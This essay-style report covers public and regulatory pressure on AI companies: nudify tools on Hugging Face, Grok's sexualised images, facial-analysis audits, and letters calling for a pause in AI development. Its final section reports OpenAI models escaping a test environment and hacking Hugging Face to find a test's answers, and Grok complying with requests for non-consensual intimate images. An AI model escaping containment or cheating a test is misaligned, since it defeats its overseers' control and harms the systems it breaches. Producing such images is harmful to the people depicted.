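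It is doubtful that 73% is a lower bound, though Bouchaud and Semenzin consider it one because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. To protect privacy, they didn't record who sent each request, so a few persistent users could have sent many of the requests, perhaps rewording them each time they saw the error. People who want to undress someone in a picture also have a reason to come to Hugging Face, since Gemini and ChatGPT refuse, while people who want to remove a background can do it almost anywhere. Bouchaud and Semenzin also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. The study is still strong evidence that people try to use these Spaces for abuse, and that the typical Space does nothing to stop them.

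It also shows why Civitai's solution wouldn't work here. An image editor doesn't depict anyone until a user uploads a photograph, and over a quarter of the requests were for ordinary jobs such as restoring an old picture. Hugging Face would have to filter how people use these tools, or make the developers do it. The company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in developers' safeguards, but said that it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole site. Bouchaud told WIRED that Hugging Face could easily do both.

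A week after publishing the study, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. The prototype suggests that Hugging Face could find the worst Spaces and demand that their developers add a filter, though it doesn't settle whether the company could filter every request. Apple has adopted a similar rule. According to Engadget's *Apple updates App Store rules*, developers of apps with user-generated content must now filter out non-consensual intimate images or risk having their apps removed from the App Store.

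### Officials respond

On 30 July 2026, within two days of the study's publication, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, the ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. She asked how the company reviewed Spaces before they went online, how many could produce non-consensual intimate images, how many it had removed, and whether it had ever tried the filtering it called impossible. Hassan asked for a reply by 20 August but mentioned no penalty for missing the deadline. Hugging Face does not appear to have published a reply.

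In France the High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the company to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content online. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reported this on the same day as Hassan's letter. Unlike a single senator, these bodies have powers of their own, though they may decide that the existing rules don't apply to a host.

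The European Parliament had already approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make non-consensual intimate images or that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. The ban was due to take effect on 2 December 2026, once the member states' governments had adopted it. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, objected that the ban is aimed at apps, while many of the tools are on Hugging Face. The safeguards clause might cover a badly protected Space, but the duty could fall on its creator, who may be anonymous and outside Europe.

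### Journalists, payment firms and legislators compared

Journalists and payment firms got results within days once they made a specific demand. But 404 Media had been reporting on Civitai for about a year and a half before payment firms forced the site to ban models of real people. Legislators have been slowest. The European Union adopted a directive against sharing sexual deepfakes in May 2024, and its parliament took another two years to approve a ban on the tools that make them. Hassan's letter came quickly because it only asked for information.

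The three also differed in how much they covered. Hugging Face removed some of the models on Transformer's list, while Civitai deleted an entire category because its payment partners demanded it. Payment firms could force this because Civitai depended on selling credits and memberships to its users. Hugging Face earns money by renting out computing power and selling services to businesses, and there is no public sign that a payment firm has threatened it. A law could cover both companies, as well as hosts that don't take card payments.

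Uploaders evaded Hugging Face's removals most easily, because they kept their accounts. Evading Civitai's ban required them to organise an archive, disguise the files and tell people where to look. Some of those who moved to Tensor.Art soon met the same restriction there. Nobody can yet tell how well uploaders will evade the new European ban. Some would probably move to hosts in other countries and lose some of the audience they have on Hugging Face.

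The journalists and researchers got Hugging Face to delete only a few pages, but their work also gave officials with more power a reason to act. Hassan drew nearly all her evidence from WIRED and AI Forensics, and El Haïry acted after hearing about the same study. 404 Media attributes Civitai's changes partly to its own reporting, which may also have made payment firms nervous about the site.

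## Does publicly naming a company change its product?

When journalists sent Hugging Face a list of models, the company removed some of them but did not change how it ran the site. Other critics have tried to get companies to change the product itself. The best measurements of whether this works come from studies of facial analysis software, because researchers tested the same products before and after publicly naming the companies.

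### The Gender Shades audit

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three services that classify people in photographs as men or women. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose service is called Face++, sold these services to software developers. The study, *Gender Shades*, was an audit, a test in which outsiders give a system chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. Buolamwini and Gebru queried each service as an ordinary customer would, so they didn't need the companies' cooperation.

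A service could fail on many darker-skinned women and still score well on the usual test photographs, because few of those showed such women. In some collections, only 5.4% of the people had darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, in which 44.6% of the faces belonged to women and 46.4% to people with darker skin. On this set, all three services made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

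The *Gender Shades* team then notified the companies, using a procedure it adapted from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program normally warns its maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. On 19 December 2017 the team sent the three companies a version of its paper that did not name them. The New York Times named them on 9 February 2018, and the team presented the full results at a conference on 24 February. The team also publicised what the companies had done in the meantime, including an update from IBM. Because the audit covered competitors, each company had to consider that a rival might fix its own product first.

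*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the same photographs, which nobody had given to the companies. It also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The gap in the table is a service's highest error rate on any group minus its lowest, in percentage points.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Days until new version | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
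|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | yes | 66 | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | yes | 189 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | yes | 190 | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | no | – | not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | no | – | not measured | 31.4 |

At the three named companies, the error rate on darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not named, still misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of these women, though neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. IBM and Microsoft referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, so the audit very probably influenced the updates.

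It is harder to say how much of the improvement the audit caused. Raji and Buolamwini had only two companies for comparison and no earlier measurement of either. If Amazon had misclassified 60% of darker-skinned women in 2017, it would have improved almost as much as Face++ without anyone naming it. The two companies also weren't chosen at random. Kairos had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, so the audit may have affected it too, and Amazon drew attention because it was promoting its software to the police. Errors fell most for darker-skinned women, but this is weaker evidence of the audit's effect than it looks. The services already made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, so any general improvement would have helped darker-skinned women most.

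The comparison also can't separate the effect of publicity from the effect of information. If the 66 days run from the private warning in December, as they appear to, IBM released its new version the day before the conference, so it must have started work before most of the public had heard of the audit. IBM may have wanted to avoid bad publicity, or it may have learned about a defect and fixed it.

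Companies had little reason to resist. The new versions' overall error rates were 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points lower, which any customer would want. Critics of a release usually ask for something that would cost the company more, such as a delay or the removal of a popular feature.

IBM's figures show why someone other than the company should do the second test. In its own reconstruction of the audit, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

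### Companies improved the task that auditors had tested

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019. By then a published audit had also named Amazon, and the company had released a new version of its product. No audit had yet covered Clarifai. The study used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin, and tested five tasks instead of one.

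On gender, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, but 19.10 for Clarifai. Amazon's result supplies some of what the earlier comparison lacked, since the company had a large gap before anyone named it and a tiny one afterwards. The two tests used different photographs, so subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake. Celebrities' faces may also be easier to classify, because companies train software on their pictures.

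Microsoft and Amazon did much worse at guessing age. Even when the researchers accepted any answer within eight years, the gaps between groups were 29.47 points for Microsoft and 29.10 for Amazon, with darker-skinned women again the worst-served group. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks that auditors have publicly tested. The results fit that explanation, but nobody had measured the age gap before, so it may have shrunk as well. Age was also the hardest task for all three companies.

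Even if a company makes its product more accurate, a larger objection can remain. Raji and colleagues argue that software which sorts people into men and women excludes non-binary people however accurate it is. Collecting more varied faces can also mean using people's photographs without their consent. IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to appear in it.

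Companies took much longer to restrict sales than to fix errors. The restrictions came in June 2020, more than two years after *Gender Shades* appeared, during mass protests for racial equality in the United States. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon stopped police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until Congress passed a law. Campaigners had used the audit as evidence, but the timing suggests that the protests, not the error rates, persuaded the companies to give up customers.

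The face audits are still the standard example. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites them to support its statement that public audits have led to improvements. They are probably still prominent after eight years partly because people rarely test a product both before and after a public complaint.

### Forty campaigns to end the use of an algorithm

*Gender Shades* led companies to repair a product. *The Fall of an Algorithm* examines campaigns to make an organisation stop building or using a system, which is a more demanding aim. The researchers started with cases they knew, went through every incident posted before 2024 in three databases, consulted experts and searched for cases outside the United States and Europe. They chose 40 cases that covered a range of fields and were documented well enough to reconstruct, and they stopped adding cases when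 new ones produced no new themes. The systems included chatbots, hiring software, facial recognition and programs that decide how much care a disabled person receives.

The campaigns tended to go through six phases, though some skipped a phase or returned to one:

1. Discovery: people learn that a system exists or that it does harm.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence, for instance by auditing the system or requesting public records.
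3. Dissemination: they take their complaint to a wider audience.
4. Dialogue: the owner answers, often after ignoring or attacking the critics at first.
5. Decision: the owner or an authority keeps, repairs or abandons the system.
6. Death: the owner winds the system down, and people it harmed may seek redress.

By the time of the study, 24 of the 40 systems had been abandoned by at least one user, in most cases by the owner's choice. Dozens of American police forces used PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen. A month after the Los Angeles police dropped it, the company changed its name to Geolitica and kept selling to others.

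Owners don't always choose freely. Two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about a program that screened reports of child abuse, Oregon's Department of Human Services decided to stop using it. The project had been running for four years, so the story very likely mattered. But a US senator had also asked the department about racial bias, and officials may have worried more about the senator than about the story's readers.

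Court cases took much longer than publicity, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose care budgets an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts before they won a settlement. But critics usually sue after an owner has already refused to change, so the delay doesn't show that publicity would have worked better for these people.

Complaints that attracted a lot of attention were more likely to get a prompt reply. People reported that Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked badly for users with darker skin, but the company did not answer until one of their tweets went viral. Zoom then invited the man who wrote the tweet to a private call. He came away convinced that the company was serious, but the public never learned what it had promised. Cases that companies handled in private were less likely to end in a solution.

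Owners also gave up consumer products sooner than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them. Stand-alone chatbots were among the easiest to abandon because nothing else depended on them. By that reasoning, critics should have a better chance of getting a public image generator withdrawn than software used inside a welfare office.

### Why 24 out of 40 is not a success rate

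Like Pi and colleagues, the researchers chose well-documented cases, which probably favours campaigns that succeeded. Suppose critics start 200 campaigns and 20 succeed, a success rate of 10%. If journalists write enough about 15 of the successes and 10 of the failures for someone to study them, a researcher who collects every documented case will have 25, of which 60% succeeded, the same proportion as in *The Fall of an Algorithm*. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the researchers did not present their cases as a representative sample.

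The finding about visibility has a similar weakness. News coverage may make companies respond, but a company's response is also news, so cases with a response get more coverage. Serious faults also attract coverage, and a company might have corrected them anyway. A better test would follow complaints from the day people made them, before anyone knew which would get coverage. The researchers also warn that their six phases may not apply to generative AI.

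### Grok and the pictures on X

The outcry over Grok is a useful test because several researchers counted images during it. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X. In late December 2025, X let users edit any picture posted there by asking Grok, and Grok's account then published the result. Many people asked it to undress women, and some asked it to undress children.

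Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson's *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). They estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) put the share at 65%, or about 3 million images over 11 days, but its definition also covered men and children. It estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children, based on 101 images in a sample of 20,000, so chance alone could make that figure wrong by about a fifth. The Center did not see users' requests and couldn't tell how many of the people shown had consented.

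The first response consisted only of statements. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported on 3 January that Grok's account had admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent repairs. A chatbot can write such a post without anyone at the company deciding anything. According to Deccan Herald (2026), Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, which put the responsibility on users. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, but X had something to lose by stopping them.

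Regulators had become involved the day before. The European Commission called the images unlawful and appalling. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom, the British media regulator, gave X until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. X then limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues date this change to 8 January and the Center for Countering Digital Hate dates it to 9 January, so it came on or just before Ofcom's deadline.

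The Center says that X acted in response to widespread condemnation, which is partly true, but the regulator Ofcom was probably the more immediate cause. About a week of condemnation had passed without a visible restriction, and X introduced one within four days of hearing from Ofcom. Ofcom might not have written without the public outcry, though, so the two causes can't be fully separated. The restriction significantly reduced the number of images, but it was also cheap for X, which could hope to sell more subscriptions.

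The change didn't satisfy critics. The British prime minister's office complained that X had turned unlawful images into "a premium service", according to The Week's *Why X faces UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* (2026). Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation, which could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to make internet providers block a site, or to make advertisers and payment companies stop working with it. California's attorney general then opened an investigation too, according to LexisNexis' *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026).

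On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. In *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue*, Storey quotes a further promise to block the creation of such pictures "in those jurisdictions where it’s illegal".

This second change is better evidence for the effect of legal pressure. Critics had been angry since the start of the month, but the national blocks and formal investigations were new. X also gave up something its paying customers wanted, and it explicitly tied part of the change to each country's law. Public opinion may explain the rest, because the ban on editing through Grok's account applied everywhere, even where no regulator had threatened X.

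### What the restrictions left out

X's changes mainly affected what Grok posted in public. Conger and colleagues found on 22 January that people could still make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website. *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, describes a more systematic test. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other in clothes and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They often told Grok that the person pictured had not consented.

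Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, or 82%. On 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43, or 67%. With so few requests, the difference could be chance, and the reporters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything. They had no results from before the first restrictions, so their test shows how much of the problem remained but not how much xAI had fixed. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests, so refusing them was technically possible and already normal among xAI's largest competitors.

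Ofcom nevertheless called X's announcement a welcome development, and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. Officials gave up some of their leverage after X removed the publicly visible images, but before anyone had established that the private service was safe. This resembles the strategic concessions that Pi and colleagues found in other disputes about AI.

Ofcom said in October that xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, had also restricted pictures of real people in the separate Grok service in January, after talks with the regulator. Ofcom had no power to investigate image creation there, because the Online Safety Act only partly covers chatbots. If the company did introduce the restriction in January, the reporters' results show that it worked badly. A shortage of safety staff may help to explain why. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle,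 2026) reports that internal documents suggest Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

In June, WIRED still found dozens of sexualised images and videos on Grok's website, including some of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that some became unavailable after WIRED asked about them. As with Hugging Face, asking about particular items got some of them removed. Canada's privacy commissioner had meanwhile published preliminary findings that xAI might have broken the law by launching the tool without proper safeguards. The commissioner had also seen no evidence that the new safeguards were effective.

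In May, SpaceX, which had become Grok's owner, told potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, some of them about Grok. That sum covers other matters too, so it doesn't measure what the images cost. But it suggests that the company had begun to treat complaints about Grok as a serious expense, which a critical newspaper article alone would rarely be.

Ofcom reported further changes only for users in Britain, where it has authority. By October, SpaceXAI had stopped people with British internet addresses from viewing or making pornography with Grok's image generator, and had prevented its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. Ofcom said both changes resulted from its talks with the company.

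X responded to the threat of a penalty much faster than regulators moved to impose one. It changed Grok's account twice within ten days of Ofcom's first message, but in October Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law. Two state attorneys general sued Musk's companies in November, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January and had not finished it by early December. Vergnolle points out that European law already required X to assess the risks of its service, and that none of X's three annual reports had mentioned Grok. If such omissions have no consequences, companies may take the next letter from a regulator less seriously.

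## Did letters calling for a pause slow AI development?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training of the most powerful models for six months. No leading laboratory did so. By the end of 2026, though, the heads of several of these laboratories were calling for slower progress, and two companies had held back some of their training. Letters calling for a pause probably contributed less to this than the behaviour of the companies' own models.

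### Six months for everyone

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that same month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter called on governments to impose a pause if companies could not arrange one quickly. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute was not asking anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw existing products.

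Even a willing company would have had trouble complying with the pause. The signatories did not say how to tell, before training a model, whether it would be more powerful than GPT-4. They also proposed no way for a company to check that its rivals had stopped, and a company that stopped alone would fall behind.

The institute had approached researchers privately and collected hundreds of signatures weeks before publication, which made the campaign less likely to stall in the way Granovetter's model predicts. Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signatures on 29 March, and the count passed 2,000 within two days. *Why They're Worried* reports over 50,000 within two months, but the institute's page showed 31,810 in August 2026. The institute may have removed names it couldn't verify. The early list included the names of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun,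 who said he had not signed.

The false names made the letter easy to criticize, but its standing depended far less on the number of signatures than on signatories like Yoshua Bengio, who had also signed the condemnation of GPT-4chan. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), published by Mila, the institute he founded, confirms that his signature was genuine.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Even a public promise from OpenAI would have been weak evidence of influence, because a company between training runs can satisfy such a request for months without changing its plans. Google announced in May that it was training its next large model, Gemini. Elon Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, launched an AI laboratory,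 xAI, in July. Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* reported that the work was "still charging ahead".

### Signing without expecting a pause

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who wrote *Why They're Worried* for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories of the letter calling for a pause. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and several did not think it was the right step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one person had not read the whole letter.

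The signatories were motivated more by the letter's possible side effects than by the prospect of a pause. Some wanted regulators or the public to pay attention, and others hoped to help developers who already wanted to slow down. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because companies didn't trust each other to stop.

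Struckman and Kupiec made a special effort to reach signatories at MIT. Only about a quarter of the people they emailed contributed, and those with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. Their results can't establish what share of all signatories expected a pause, but they show that signing was poor evidence that someone expected one.

This weakens the letter as a source of common knowledge. Readers could learn from the list that many experts were worried, but a company deciding whether to pause needed to know whether its competitors would pause too. The signatures of a thousand professors could not show that, especially if the professors themselves doubted it. The letter was better suited to attracting attention, because journalists and politicians could respond to it without knowing whether Vardi agreed with every line.

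### The "Stochastic Parrots" reply

The first work cited in the letter was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Its authors, who included Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, criticised the letter in a reply that the DAIR Institute (2023) published on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking AI-generated media, but accused the signatories of spreading fear and hype about imaginary "powerful digital minds" while ignoring harm that companies were already doing. They listed worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

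Bender, Gebru and their colleagues also disagreed with the letter's proposed remedy. They wanted laws that would require companies to disclose their training data and how they built their models, and hold them accountable for what the models produce. They argued that asking how fast the race should go takes the race for granted, when companies choose to race for profit and could build something else. They wanted the people most affected, such as migrants, artists and gig workers, to have a say in that choice, rather than leave it to academics.

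The letter addressed some current harms. Its signatories asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, and they called for companies to be liable for harm caused by AI. The people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had many of the same worries as the critics, including misinformation, lost jobs and concentrated power, and most did not share the more apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter.

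Still, the critics were right that the main demand, a pause in training new models, would have done nothing about the models companies were already selling. Better wording could not have resolved the disagreement over a pause, because people who think the worst harm will come from future systems have a reason to want one anyway, while people who think it comes from present products have little reason to.

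Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, objected on more tactical grounds. He told Axios that the organisers were "virtue signaling", as if only they cared about humanity, and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Hoffman had a commercial interest in continuing development, as did everyone else who could have agreed to pause.

### Did the letter win attention?

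The letter's defenders also claimed that it made people take the dangers of AI seriously. Axios credited it with helping to make it normal to express deep fears about AI. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, was by then putting his hopes in a British AI safety summit planned for November 2023, which Axios called a subtle change of goal. A success that campaigners asked for at the start is better evidence that a letter worked than one they name afterwards, because they can nearly always find some welcome event in the following six months.

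In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT just before December 2022, and millions of people tried it over the following months. Researchers cannot use two surveys eight months apart to separate the effect of a letter calling for a pause from the effect of using ChatGPT. They would need to question people immediately before and after the letter, and compare those who had heard of it with similar people who had not.

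Politicians' references to the letter are easier to trace. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the European Union's AI Act answered the letter publicly. They rejected some of its more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI needed serious political attention, and they called for a world summit. Their response is good evidence that legislators noticed the letter, but it isn't evidence that the letter produced the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed two years earlier.

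The letter probably increased attention to AI, though nobody has shown by how much. ChatGPT would have put AI in the news anyway. But in the letter, a large group of respected people said that the companies should stop, which gave reporters a dispute to cover and politicians something to respond to.

### Two shorter statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, it said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, which was easy to do because it did not ask them to stop anything. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament that September.

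In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. The Center for AI Safety described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. More than 134,000 people signed, over four times as many as signed the pause letter.

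Developers kept building more capable models, but the demand has since gained supporters in Congress. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control. The bill resembles the statement, but by then the two politicians could also point to a year of alarming incidents.

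### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the AI companies published their own statement, "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Willison gives a later figure of 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger thezvi noted that Musk's company was conspicuously missing, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

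| Company | Share of employees who signed | Signatories | Employees (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The employee counts come from LinkedIn and are approximate. The shares are small, but they include many senior researchers, and employees who didn't sign didn't necessarily disagree. Signing was presumably less risky at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed too. Anthropic may also attract more people who worry about AI. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some still saw a risk in being identified.

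The signatories worried that AI would soon do much of the work of AI research, and that each generation of models would then build the next (recursive self-improvement) faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing such development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the people he had spoken to didn't want a pause but wanted to have the option.

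In 2023 the signatories asked companies to stop immediately and left them to work out how to trust each other. The 2026 signatories focused on that problem. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody could slow the whole field. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI researcher, suggested starting with more openness about what companies were training and using internally, much as Askell and colleagues had suggested in 2019. Wolfe also wanted ways for countries to verify each other's conduct.

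The narrower request also let people sign without agreeing about much else. The Decoder pointed out that the signatories disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought companies had to coordinate a slowdown to survive, while his colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the statement far too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also objected that "emerging risks" could mean either the break-ins that had already happened or the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but considered this acceptable in return for so many important signatures.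 The vague wording may do more harm than thezvi allowed, because a government could fund a few studies of pacing tools and say it had done what the signatories asked.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement almost immediately. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). "Pacing the Frontier" was therefore closer to a joint appeal to the government by the companies and some of their staff than to a concession employees had forced from their employers. The companies could easily endorse it because it required nothing of them.

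### The chief executives call for a slowdown

On 12 September Amodei went further in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and asked companies to slow the rate at which they improved their models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the plan:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
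2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei did not propose to halt training. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, all expressed agreement that weekend. Altman also promised to admit evaluators, but this did not commit him to slower training, and none of the three said how much their company would slow down.

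Critics attacked the proposal for different reasons. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked why companies needed the government's help when they could simply agree not to build superintelligence, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the large companies "a cartel by any other name". In The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna said the plan didn't go "nearly far enough" and demanded a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties for companies whose models break the law.

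The prisoner's dilemma is one answer to Sacks's question, but a convenient one for a company that would rather not hold back. A better test of the company's sincerity is whether it accepts some of the disadvantage of holding back before other companies do.

On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Anthropic will use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and may extend the delay.

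Amodei also asked for a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days and exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The difference is roughly what one would expect from a company willing to give up a small lead voluntarily, but a larger one only if every company has to do the same.

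None of this persuaded Amodei to support the pause requested in 2023. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believed companies could build it safely. Only the first of these reasons would disappear if every country took part. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complained that Amodei had never said whether he would want a pause that included everyone.

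### The subscribers' lawsuit

Within a week of Amodei's first essay, the statements of agreement had led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers would get less for their money. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs date most of the coordination to 12 September, when the executives responded to Amodei in public. They also cite "Pacing the Frontier" as a sign that the coordination had begun months before.

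The plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down together, which the signatories of both the 2023 and 2026 letters thought necessary, but not to a company slowing down by itself. The plaintiffs may struggle to show that a few approving posts amounted to an agreement, especially as nobody named a rate or a date. Even a weak case can make company lawyers nervous, though. Companies can most easily reduce the legal risk by saying less about what they would do if others slowed down, but those statements would help rivals trust each other.

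Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver for conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for a waiver to start working on safety.

### The letter or the break-in?

A week before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. The incident may have caused both the letter and the executives' change of mind, which makes it a rival explanation for what followed.

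For OpenAI, the break-in is clearly the better explanation. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training. The pause began in late July and lasted about two weeks. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that another OpenAI model escaped from its test environment on 20 September, and that the company again stopped training its most advanced models. Both times, OpenAI said it needed the time to repair its security, which explains the pauses without the letters.

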